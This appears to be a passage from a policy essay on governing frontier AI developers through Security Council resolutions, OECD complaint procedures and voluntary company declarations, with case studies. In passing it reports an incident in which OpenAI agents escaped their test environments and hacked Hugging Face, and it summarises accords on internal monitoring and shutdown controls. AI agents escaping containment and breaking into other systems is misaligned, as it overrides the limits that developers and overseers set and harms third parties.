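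Borlini calls resolutions of this type "quasi-legislative" because they spare the Council the slow process of negotiating and ratifying a treaty. The main complaint against Resolution 1540 was that fifteen states were in effect legislating for all the others. In the debate before the vote, some governments doubted that the text needed Chapter VII. Brazil's delegate thought Article 25 was enough to make it binding, according to Security Council Report, while the American delegate wanted Chapter VII so that the Council could impose binding requirements, and added that the draft was "not about enforcement".

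The UN Security Council's 1540 Committee collects national reports, keeps a record of each country's laws and matches governments that need help with those that offer it. It cannot punish anyone. By 2022 all but eight UN members had submitted at least one report, a high rate for a UN reporting duty, but a country that has reported may still lack adequate laws. Controls on biological materials have lagged behind those on nuclear materials.

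A resolution similar to Resolution 1540 could order every state to regulate its AI developers, and governments that dislike treaties could not opt out. It could require laws on testing models before release and on securing their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief can copy. But Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as one "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", a definition meant for terrorists and smugglers. It fits frontier developers poorly because they operate lawfully and with their governments' encouragement. The resolution's rules on guarding materials would be a better template, since they also cover legitimate businesses such as chemical plants. However, those rules rest on decades of agreement about which substances are dangerous and in what quantities, and no comparable agreement exists for AI models.

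Resolution 1540 may already be relevant to AI. It requires states to control related materials, which include technology on their national control lists that could be used to design a biological weapon. If a government listed certain models, the existing text would arguably require it to keep them from people who might misuse them. But each government decides what goes on its own list, so the United States would decide whether to list American models.

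### The Council hears from the AI companies

On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. It had discussed AI before, including in September 2025, when South Korea's president spoke at a debate recorded by the United Nations. France, which held the rotating presidency, called the new meeting and had to justify the Council's involvement. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in biology, chemistry and computer security, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. An incident in July helped its case, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

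Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was one of four outside speakers. The others were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared system for reporting them. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models. This last proposal is close to what the evaluator in the refusal example wants, and Amodei's own company would have to provide the access. However, he was offering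 that access to states, and it might not extend to an independent evaluator.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, agreed with the executives' warning to governments that companies could not be left to prevent a disaster by themselves. He promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 next year, Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could…*. His choice to point to the G20 during a Security Council meeting suggests that he expected little from the Council.

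Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". A year earlier, he had told a UN debate, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Axios, 2025).

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and hoped for an early global framework with broad consensus, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He called for better regulation and joint international responses to emergencies. He also defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology and criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, a criticism presumably aimed at Washington. On 24 November he told another Council debate that AI could help keep the peace or escalate conflicts, Xinhua's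 *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports. China's position is much friendlier to the UN than the American one. But Fu was talking about coordination between governments, and nothing in his reported remarks suggests that China would let the Council give orders to a Chinese developer.

Russia's deputy ambassador said more bluntly that states should decide on controls at the national level, and that any talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026).

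### A refusal under two vetoes

An American developer that refuses an outside evaluator and releases its model breaches no Security Council resolution, because none deals with the testing of AI models. The Council could adopt a general resolution on testing, modelled on Resolution 1540, or it could declare the release a threat to the peace and act against the company itself. The United States could veto either. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain only from votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes, so the United States could vote on sanctions against an American company. Other states could not get around the veto through a sanctions committee, because an American objection there would keep the developer off the list.

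The United States seems unlikely at present to vote at the UN for compulsory testing, which the administration has declined to impose at home. In June President Trump ordered agencies to design a framework under which developers give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. The framework is voluntary, and the order rejects mandatory licensing, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*.

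China's veto protects Chinese developers in the same way, and the British and French vetoes could protect Google DeepMind's London laboratories and Mistral. Countries such as Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have no veto to protect their developers, but they all have powerful partners on the Council. OMM was an easier target because it was caught carrying weapons for a government that already had few defenders, and even then it kept most of its fleet moving for more than a year.

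The Council might be more useful against people who steal a frontier model. The United States and China both have reason to fear a criminal or terrorist group obtaining one, much as all five permanent members in 2004 feared terrorists obtaining a nuclear weapon. A resolution that ordered every state to outlaw such theft and to make developers protect their model weights could conceivably avoid a veto from either country. It would apply to OpenAI or Anthropic through American law, and it would cover their physical and computer security without giving the evaluator a right to enter.

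## The OECD Guidelines and their national contact points

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises already apply to American frontier developers, and no permanent member of the Security Council can veto a complaint under them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, first adopted the Guidelines in 1976. They are joint recommendations from governments to companies on subjects such as human rights, the environment, bribery, tax and technology. Companies have no legal duty to follow them. The 52 adhering governments, including that of the United States, have one firm obligation, which is to each run a national contact point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and handles complaints against companies.

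The Guidelines cover any company that operates in an adhering country or has its headquarters in one, even if the company has not signed anything. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies everywhere should take much the same care, but those principles have no complaints office.

In 2023 the adhering governments widened the chapter on science and technology. According to Ropes & Gray's *OECD Publishes Responsible AI Due Diligence Guidance for Multinational Enterprise*, it now recommends due diligence on scientific research and on the development, financing, sale, licensing and use of technology. Accountability Console's *A guide to National Contact Points (NCPs) for the OECD Guidelines* explains that companies should also consider foreseeable misuse of their products, including by authoritarian governments. A frontier developer should therefore look for possible harm while building a model,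 a stage that the Council of Europe's AI convention largely exempts.

### How a complaint proceeds

The official name for a complaint is a specific instance. Individuals, trade unions and campaign groups can all file one if they have an interest in the matter. It can concern past harm or harm that a company's plans might cause. It then goes through up to five steps:

1. **Coordination.** If several adhering countries are involved, their contact points agree on which of them will lead. It is usually the one in the company's home country.
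2. **Initial assessment.** The contact point checks that the complainant has a real interest, that the Guidelines cover the company, and that credible evidence links its activities to the problem. It also considers whether court cases or other proceedings would get in the way, and whether taking the case would serve the purposes of the Guidelines. Acceptance does not mean that the company did anything wrong.
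3. **Good offices.** The contact point offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation.
4. **Final statement.** The contact point publishes an account of the case, often with recommendations. Some contact points also issue a determination, which is a finding on whether the company observed the Guidelines.
5. **Follow-up.** The contact point asks the parties, typically about a year later, what has changed.

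A company can refuse to take part or withdraw partway through, and the contact point cannot fine it or order it to compensate anyone. A critical finding is also far from certain. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) reports that only seven of the 52 contact points issued determinations in cases that closed between 2023 and 2025.

### Counting cases, agreements and remedies

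The OECD's figures for 2025 come from the contact points' own reports. The figures combine complaints received that year with complaints closed that year, many of which were several years old.

| Stage | Number in 2025 | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 120 | All new complaints, 71% of them from individuals |
| Closed | 56 | All complaints that ended during the year |
| Accepted | 30 | Closed complaints that had passed the initial assessment |
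| Mediated | About 12 | 40% of the accepted complaints |
| Agreed | 7 | All agreements that contact points helped to bring about |

The 120 new complaints were more than double the previous record. The OECD also reports that 25% of mediated cases ended in agreement, which would be about three cases, down from 57% in 2024 and 73% in 2023. The other four agreements presumably came from less formal talks. Among the cases that ended without agreement, the most common reason was that the company had declined mediation (39%, down from 59% the year before).

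An agreement may promise a new policy but do nothing for the people who were harmed. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that represents civil society at the OECD, therefore examines whether complaints led to remedy, and covers only those from communities and NGOs. For 2018, the OECD reported some kind of agreement in four of the eleven cases that went to mediation, whereas OECD Watch's *The State of Remedy under the OECD Guidelines* (2019) found remedy in only two of the cases that NGOs had brought. An earlier OECD Watch review of 250 complaints over fifteen years concluded that they had almost never held a company to account, according to SOMO's *OECD watchdog calls for reform of failing complaint system*. OECD Watch's *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024* counted three agreements in that year's concluded civil society cases, plus one that the parties reached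 outside the process.

Contact points also often fail to check what happens after a case ends. Sixteen of the cases that ended in 2024 had plans for follow-up, but contact points reported following up on their recommendations in only six cases in 2025. In two of those six, the company had done everything the contact point recommended, and in another two it had done none of it. In the remaining two, the contact point published the parties' views and drew no conclusion.

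### Eighty-five companies in Congo

The Guidelines had an early test during the war in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In October 2002 the UN Panel of Experts (2002) published a list of companies that it considered in violation of them. The list had 85 names, including Anglo American, Barclays, Bayer and De Beers, according to UN Wire's *Senior African Officials, Multinationals Implicated In Exploitation* (2002). In separate lists, the panel recommended financial restrictions on 29 companies and 54 individuals. The complaints procedure was only two years old, and contact points took several more years to receive their first hundred cases.

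The Security Council soon softened the panel's approach. In January 2003 it gave the panel six months to verify its findings, talk with the companies and revise the lists if necessary (UN Panel of Experts, 2003). That report, issued in October, marked many of the cases as resolved. According to an OECD case summary, seven of the eight Canadian companies on the original list needed "no further action". The panel left the eighth, Kakanda Development Corporation, to the Canadian government. Canada's contact point followed up with the company, which replied with a letter.

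A Belgian transport company with a French parent had not answered the panel's questions. Another OECD summary records that the Belgian contact point closed its case for lack of evidence, and that the French one closed its own after consulting the Belgians. Even when a case was described as "resolved", much could also remain undisclosed. When Corporate Watch, a British research group, asked how the panel had settled its case against the businessman John Bredenkamp, his representatives said he had agreed to adopt the Guidelines for one joint venture and that the UK contact point would monitor this. Corporate Watch found the answers general and incomplete. The campaign group RAID also published a report on the affair, *Unanswered questions*.

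The panel could accuse companies without having to prove its case, and the contact points had no power to collect the missing evidence. If UN inspectors accused a frontier developer of skipping safety tests, a contact point would have the same difficulty unless the inspectors could share their evidence.

### Gamma International

Gamma International UK sold FinFisher, software that lets police secretly read a target's messages and listen to their conversations. On 1 February 2013 the campaign group Privacy International and four other organisations complained to the UK contact point that Bahrain had used FinFisher against pro-democracy activists, some of whom security forces then detained and tortured. The complainants said Gamma should have foreseen this and had no adequate human rights policy.

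Gamma replied through lawyers that it sold only to governments and would not confirm or deny who its customers were. It also rejected a remote off-switch for cases of abuse, saying that nobody would buy a system that had one. An AI developer that runs its models on its own servers could not make this argument, since it can cut off a customer at any time. The UK National Contact Point (2013) accepted the complaint in June because an analysis had linked Gamma to the spyware that the activists received.

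The contact point issued its final statement in December 2014. According to Privacy International's *OECD Complaint v. Gamma (Surveillance Technology Exports from UK to Bahrain)*, it could not verify that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it still found the company's conduct inconsistent with the Guidelines on several counts, including due diligence and the lack of a human rights policy. Citizen Lab's *OECD Finds Actions of Gamma International to be in Violation* (2015) reports that the contact point also said Gamma's legal representative had "raised obstacles" and the company had not acted in good faith. The contact point recommended better due diligence, more openness and cooperation with official remedy processes for victims.

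A year later the contact point asked for an update and Gamma did not answer. The UK National Contact Point's *Follow up statement after recommendations in complaint from Privacy International* (2016) concluded that the company had made "no progress (or effort)". By then the British company had not traded for more than two years, so it had little reason to care about the outcome. The most useful evidence had come from Gamma files leaked in August 2014, which appeared to show the company corresponding with a Bahraini customer.

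National law eventually did more damage. Gamma's German sister company, by then also called FinFisher, shut down in 2022 after Munich prosecutors investigating unlicensed exports to Turkey moved to seize its bank accounts.

The UK contact point's criticism of Gamma was not typical either. Privacy International and its partners had filed a parallel complaint in Germany against Trovicor, another surveillance company. The German contact point rejected most of that complaint and agreed to examine only Trovicor's general risk management, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *UK rebukes German-British software company Gamma*.

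### China Gold and Canadian trade support

Canada has tried to discourage companies from refusing to take part. In March 2013 a landslide at a mine in Tibet killed 83 workers asleep in their camp. The mine belonged to China Gold International Resources, a Vancouver-based company with a Chinese state-owned parent. In January 2014 the Canada Tibet Committee complained to the Canadian contact point, alleging that the company had ignored warnings about the site and that there had been forced evictions and discriminatory hiring. China Gold declined to respond.

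That November, with the case still open, the Canadian government announced that mining and energy companies that refused a contact point's offer of dialogue would lose official support abroad, including embassy lobbying, letters of support and places on trade missions. Export Development Canada, the state's export lender, would also take a refusal into account. The contact point told China Gold about the new policy and gave it more time to reconsider, but the company did not reply.

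The Canada Tibet Committee said in a press release that China Gold would be subject to withdrawal of trade support (Business and Human Rights Centre's *Canada Tibet Committee commentary on final statement*). The Canadian National Contact Point's *Final Statement on the Request for Review* (2015) is a little softer, saying that the refusal "will be taken into consideration" if the company applies for support. To regain access, the company must either bring a request to the contact point or show that it has held good-faith talks with the complainant. Nothing in the statement suggests that China Gold was receiving support or had asked for it. Because China Gold has a state-owned parent in Beijing, it could probably manage without Canadian trade missions.

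Still, the policy penalized companies for staying silent, without requiring a new treaty or a court case. The penalty would matter more in an industry that depends on government help to sell abroad. Few governments have copied the policy, although the OECD reports that 17% of contact points now tell the officials who decide on export credits and similar benefits when companies are involved in complaints.

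### Technology companies

No published specific instance appears to concern a frontier AI model. But complaints about the information and communication sector, which includes AI and social media companies, are becoming more common. Contact points received 13 in 2025, and the sector's share of new cases was nearly twice its historical average. The one prominent complaint about OpenAI went to UN human rights experts and concerned the climate, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *OpenAI faces complaint to UN Special Procedures*.

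The closest precedent is a case against Uber. In April 2021 an international alliance of app-based drivers complained to the Dutch contact point about pay, safety and the way Uber blocked drivers from its app. The two sides could not agree on terms for mediation. Four years later, in May 2025, the contact point found that Uber had fallen short in three areas, including blocking drivers without enough transparency or a proper way to appeal. It also pointed to the risks of letting algorithms make such decisions. The case shows that a contact point outside the United States can examine an American technology company like Uber and publish a finding against it.

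Other technology cases had mixed results. In 2014 the UK contact point rejected a complaint about six telecoms companies and the mass interception of private communications (UK National Contact Point's *UK NCP initial assessment* (2014)). Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company, agreed to mediation over the sale of its business in Myanmar, which campaigners feared would give dangerous people access to customers' data. The parties signed a memorandum but later disagreed about how to carry it out. In December 2025 the Norwegian contact point found that Telenor's due diligence had been insufficient.

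### The 2026 guidance on AI

In February 2026 the OECD released its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI at a summit in India. According to the OECD, all its members back the guidance, along with 17 partner governments and the EU. The guidance is voluntary, and its backers include the United States, which opposes global governance of AI.

The guidance addresses companies that supply money, data or hardware for AI, companies that develop or operate AI systems, and companies that use them. It applies the OECD's standard six steps of due diligence. For a developer, they come to roughly this:

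1. Adopt a policy on responsible AI and give oversight bodies and managers the job of carrying it out.
2. Look for possible harm in the data, in the model and in how people interact with the system, and examine the most serious risks first. This includes harmful uses of a system that its designers meant to be harmless.
3. Stop activities that cause harm, and make plans to prevent or reduce future harm.
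4. Track whether these measures work.
5. Publish relevant findings and explain what the company did about them.
6. Help to put things right for anyone the company has harmed.

A developer that followed these steps in good faith would test a new model for dangerous capabilities and delay the release if it found any it could not control. But the steps do not require it to give an outside evaluator access. The guidance gives practical examples of each step, which the OECD says are not an exhaustive checklist and will not suit every situation.

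OECD Watch called the final guidance disappointing but still useful. It mainly objected that the guidance does not set out the wide range of harm that AI can do to people, workers and the environment. It also said the guidance should have warned about repressive governments as users of AI, and should have stated openly where other AI standards fall short on consulting affected people and providing remedy. It liked the guidance's broad coverage of companies and its emphasis on talking to people whom AI systems affect.

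The first of these criticisms matters most for complaints. Someone who alleges poor due diligence has to show what a careful company would have looked for, which is easier if the official guidance names the danger. An evaluator worried about cyberattacks would have to rely largely on other standards to show this.

### The case for mediation

National contact points cost very little to run. The whole network had the equivalent of 93 full-time staff in 2025, fewer than two per country. A complainant does not need to prove a breach of law, and the contact point publishes its final statement even if the company does not take part.

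Publicity sometimes takes years to work. In 2019 three human rights groups complained to the UK contact point about Bonsucro, a body that certifies sugar producers, because it had readmitted a Thai company accused of abuses in Cambodia. Mediation failed, and in 2022 the contact point found that Bonsucro had not done proper due diligence. The parties resumed talks in January 2025, after the contact point followed up, and reached an agreement almost six years after the complaint.

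The Guidelines can also influence binding law. The OECD has counted 21 legislative measures on due diligence in 11 jurisdictions, and nine contact points say their country's laws or policies on responsible business mention them or give them a role. A contact point's finding that a company ignored foreseeable risks could help a claimant or regulator who later relies on such a law. But legislators mostly wrote these laws with factories, mines and farms in mind. France's 2017 law, for instance, applies to companies based there with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, so it almost certainly doesn't cover Mistral.

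OECD Watch's *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) finds that many complaints contributed to remedy or changed business practices, but concludes that voluntary standards are not enough and calls for binding regulation. That conclusion seems right for frontier AI, because mediation works best when each side has something to offer the other. In a wage dispute, for example, the company may want to end a strike. A developer that wants to release a model next week has little to gain from talking to an evaluator who might delay the release.

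### Taking the refusal to a contact point

The US contact point, which is in the State Department, still appeared to be functioning at the end of 2025. The OECD lists it as having two to three full-time staff and holding two to four promotional events that year. It received 16% of all complaints from 2023 to 2025, more than any other contact point. Global NAPs' *USA* records that the Biden administration had promised to strengthen it with a new advisory body and changes to its confidentiality policy.

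If an American developer refused an evaluator, the evaluator could file a complaint there. It would probably argue that releasing a powerful model without independent testing falls short of the due diligence that the Guidelines recommend. The developer could answer that it had done its own tests, and the Guidelines don't clearly settle which of them is right. The developer could also ignore the complaint. The US contact point has traditionally declined to rule on whether companies observed the Guidelines, so its final statement might only record that the developer did not take part. Cases that ended in 2025 took 29 months on average, against a target of 12 to 14. In 29 months, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times.

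The evaluator might do better with the British or Dutch contact point, since both have criticised companies by name. It would need to show that the developer operated in that country and that the problem had some connection to it. Even then, the case might be passed to the US contact point, because the contact point in the company's home country led 67% of the cases closed in 2025 where the company and the problem were in different adhering countries.

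China does not adhere to the Guidelines and has no contact point, so a complaint about a Chinese developer would have to go to the contact point of a country where the developer does business. Such a complaint can have some effect. In June 2023 two French members of parliament complained about Shein, the Chinese-Singaporean clothing retailer. Shein took part in mediation, which failed, and in September 2025 the French contact point found several breaches of the Guidelines. Shein disputed the analysis, but it had begun to formalise a sustainability policy after the complaint.

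Governments could discourage refusals by copying Canada. The Trump administration set up a programme in 2025 to promote exports of American AI, and it could make this support conditional on cooperation with evaluators, but it has shown no interest in doing so. Other governments could decline to buy from a developer that ignored their contact point. They would have to change their own purchasing rules but would not need American consent.

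## Declarations that companies sign alongside governments

The OECD Guidelines apply to companies that never agreed to them, and some of those companies ignore them. Since 2024, frontier developers have agreed to several texts on AI safety, usually at a meeting that a government or head of state called. Officials or a neutral host draft a page or two, often with the companies' help. Once the executives agree, the host publishes the text with a list of names. The promise comes from the company rather than its government and needs no ratification.

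These declarations are not usually contracts. Courts generally enforce a promise only if those who made it intended it to be legally binding, and the wording of most declarations suggests that the signatories did not. A company that breaks one may still damage its standing with its staff, customers or investors.

### A seat for companies

Ian Bremmer, who heads the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The AI Power Paradox* (2023) that large technology companies should attend summits and sign agreements alongside governments. They think these companies hold something close to sovereign power in the digital world they have built, and that governments cannot keep up with AI without the companies' expertise. They also think governance has to cover every important developer, because a single dangerous model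 could do harm everywhere. Bremmer and Suleyman accept that companies have no democratic mandate, but they see no chance of effective governance without their participation.

One objection is that companies would then write the rules that apply to them. Summit hosts want well-known companies to sign, so a company can refuse until the commitments go little further than what it already does. Suleyman was also running a developer, Inflection AI, when he wrote the essay. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to separate companies' expertise from their signatures, which the essay treats together. Governments can draw on what companies know without needing them to sign.

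Since 1919, each member country of the International Labour Organization (ILO) has sent two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, all of whom vote on labour treaties. Employers can influence the outcome but can't decide it alone, and the treaties bind states. No AI declaration so far has given evaluators or the public a comparable vote.

### Who agreed to what

| Text | Companies | Governments | Notable absentees |
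|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May 2024 | 16 at first and later 20, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu | None as parties; Britain and South Korea hosted the summit | DeepSeek, Alibaba |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | United States | Microsoft, Amazon, all foreign developers |
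| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Synthesia | France, Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone | Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia; the United States and China |
| Dumfries House Principles, 4 December 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon took part | None as parties; King Charles III convened the talks | Meta and xAI are not among the companies the organisers named |

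OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that appear in all four rows.

### The Seoul commitments

In Seoul the companies promised to assess the risks of their models before training and before release. Each agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework explaining these measures before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

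That is a stronger promise than anything in the three later texts, but each company sets its own thresholds and can change them. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could loosen its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. The duty on outside testing is also weak. Companies should consider the results of external evaluations, including those by their home governments, "as appropriate", and should explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part.

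No one was assigned to check whether companies kept the commitments. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. About two in five signatories had therefore missed it, and they faced no consequences.

A dispute over whether Google had kept its Seoul promises likewise had no committee or judge to settle it. The company released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a first, short account of its safety tests. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model.

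### The White House accord

Six days after Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States wanted no new global governance of AI, President Trump signed an accord with six American companies. It is a national text, but it comes from the host state that matters most, and it covers outside evaluation. ("Super intelligence" in its title is simply Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain.)

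According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page accord calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
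4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which is roughly what critics of giving companies a formal role fear. The text leaves open whether Congress or regulators should later turn any of these commitments into law.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the administration announced no way of enforcing it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball points out that Trump did not name the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and so might have treated a broken safety promise as deception. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only "robust legal liability",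 regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg defended the accord as a start.

The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company should also "aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee by that date, and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would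 happen to a company that missed one.

The auditor is still an improvement on Seoul, where a company could involve no outsiders as long as it said so. But each company hires its own auditor, who may check whether controls work without ever testing what a new model can do.

### The Paris Call, read closely

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose published versions list different signatories. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese developer Sakana AI and the civil society groups. Unlike the Canadian version, the Dutch version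 and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that need immediate results.

According to Stanciuc, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions but did not sign. Google's absence is more awkward for the British government, which signed the Call, because Google has the largest frontier laboratory in London.

The verbs in the declaration matter, as they do in a Security Council resolution. Frontier developers "commit" to only a few things:

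- They will disclose what their models can do, along with known limits and risks.
- They will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- They will build ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- They will work on a clear governance structure with independent oversight.

On other subjects, the companies only "acknowledge" or "recognize" something. One is abliteration, a way of removing the safeguards from a model whose weights are public. Governments likewise recognize that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but do not promise to pass such a law. Companies and governments will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about incidents.

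The developers' promise to support evaluation has a further qualification, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already admits evaluators has promised to continue when it thinks this appropriate, and one that admits none could argue that its existing practice is to refuse.

In the toughest sentence, all the signatories promise to comply strictly with demanding safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", while those authorities supervise them and independent evaluators test the models. National governments define and supervise this duty, even though it looks like an international one. A company already had to comply with any compulsory standard an authority had set, and it has nothing to comply with where no authority has set one, as with pre-release testing under US federal law.

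The word "recognized" could make some difference. Suppose the British government formally recognised a testing protocol that no British law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic would have promised strict compliance with it, since the sentence isn't limited to a company's home authorities. The companies would surely dispute that reading, and no court could settle it, but refusing to comply would at least embarrass them. The Call also mentions the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which could help several governments recognise the same protocol.

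CeSIA, the French AI safety centre that said the Call has no means of enforcement, helped to organise a 2025 appeal for governments to agree on "red lines" that AI must not cross, but the Call contains none. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk, so each developer still decides how much danger is too much. It also creates no secretariat, deadline or penalty. Macron was more positive and said the meeting had obtained commitments "from all" on independent evaluation, on sharing alerts after serious incidents and on making developers responsible. His account doesn't address CeSIA's complaint, which was about what happens when someone breaks such commitments.

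### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles brought AI executives together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts private policy discussions, ran the confidential talks that followed. The ten principles were released at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), they call for AI to serve people and the environment, and for humans to remain responsible for the most consequential decisions. LaCasse adds that developers are to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design".

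It is unclear whether anyone signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) describes people from those companies as participants who contributed to the principles, and disclaims any aim of prescribing a regulatory system. The principles carry no penalties, but *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (Thesis9, 2026) suggests that critics could later quote them against the companies.

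The four texts do not get steadily stricter over time. Only the oldest contains a promise to stop building a dangerous model, and the newest is the vaguest. Outside evaluation has become more regular, but the companies mostly set its terms.

### Do companies keep their pledges?

The best evidence comes from eight earlier voluntary commitments, which seven companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023. These included testing models before release, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues graded all sixteen companies on their public disclosures, using a detailed rubric based on the commitments.

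The sixteen companies scored a little over half on average, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. They did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a promise, but the company may still have kept it. It may have good reasons not to disclose how it guards its model weights. A high score can also mislead, because a company can publish excellent documents and still behave badly. OpenAI, the top scorer, ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to a *New York Times* report that Duball describes. Wang and colleagues sensibly concluded that companies should have to disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

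Government testers now have more formal access to models than in the period studied. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, announced agreements that allow it to evaluate models before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

Part of the Seoul pledge has also become law in California, where several of the companies have their headquarters. Since January 2026, the state has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers still write their own frameworks, and the fine is tiny compared with their revenue. But a company that promises outside evaluation in its framework and then skips it may now be breaking the law. The voluntary pledge helped lead to a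 binding rule, as supporters of pledges often hope, but a state legislature had to enact it.

### The Bangladesh Accord

The garment industry made company promises enforceable without a new law. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of whom made clothes for foreign brands. The brands had commissioned inspections, but these failed to prevent the collapse. Within weeks, dozens of brands, including H&M, Inditex and Primark, signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global trade union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 brands eventually signed.

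The Accord was a contract. Each brand agreed to disclose its supplier factories, help pay for independent inspectors, make sure that suppliers could afford repairs and stop buying from any that refused to make them. The unions could enforce those duties in three steps:

1. A union takes its complaint to a steering committee with equal numbers of union and company members and a neutral chair from the ILO. The committee has 21 days to decide.
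2. Either side can appeal to arbitration, in which private judges give a final and binding decision.
3. If the losing company doesn't comply, the winner asks a court in the company's home country to enforce the award.

The third step relies on the New York Convention of 1958, under which more than 170 states, including the United States and China, have agreed that their courts will enforce foreign arbitration awards. A court can refuse only on narrow grounds, such as an unfair procedure or a conflict with public policy. The host state still has to enforce the award, but it agreed to do so decades ago, and a judge can order enforcement without any new decision by the president or Congress.

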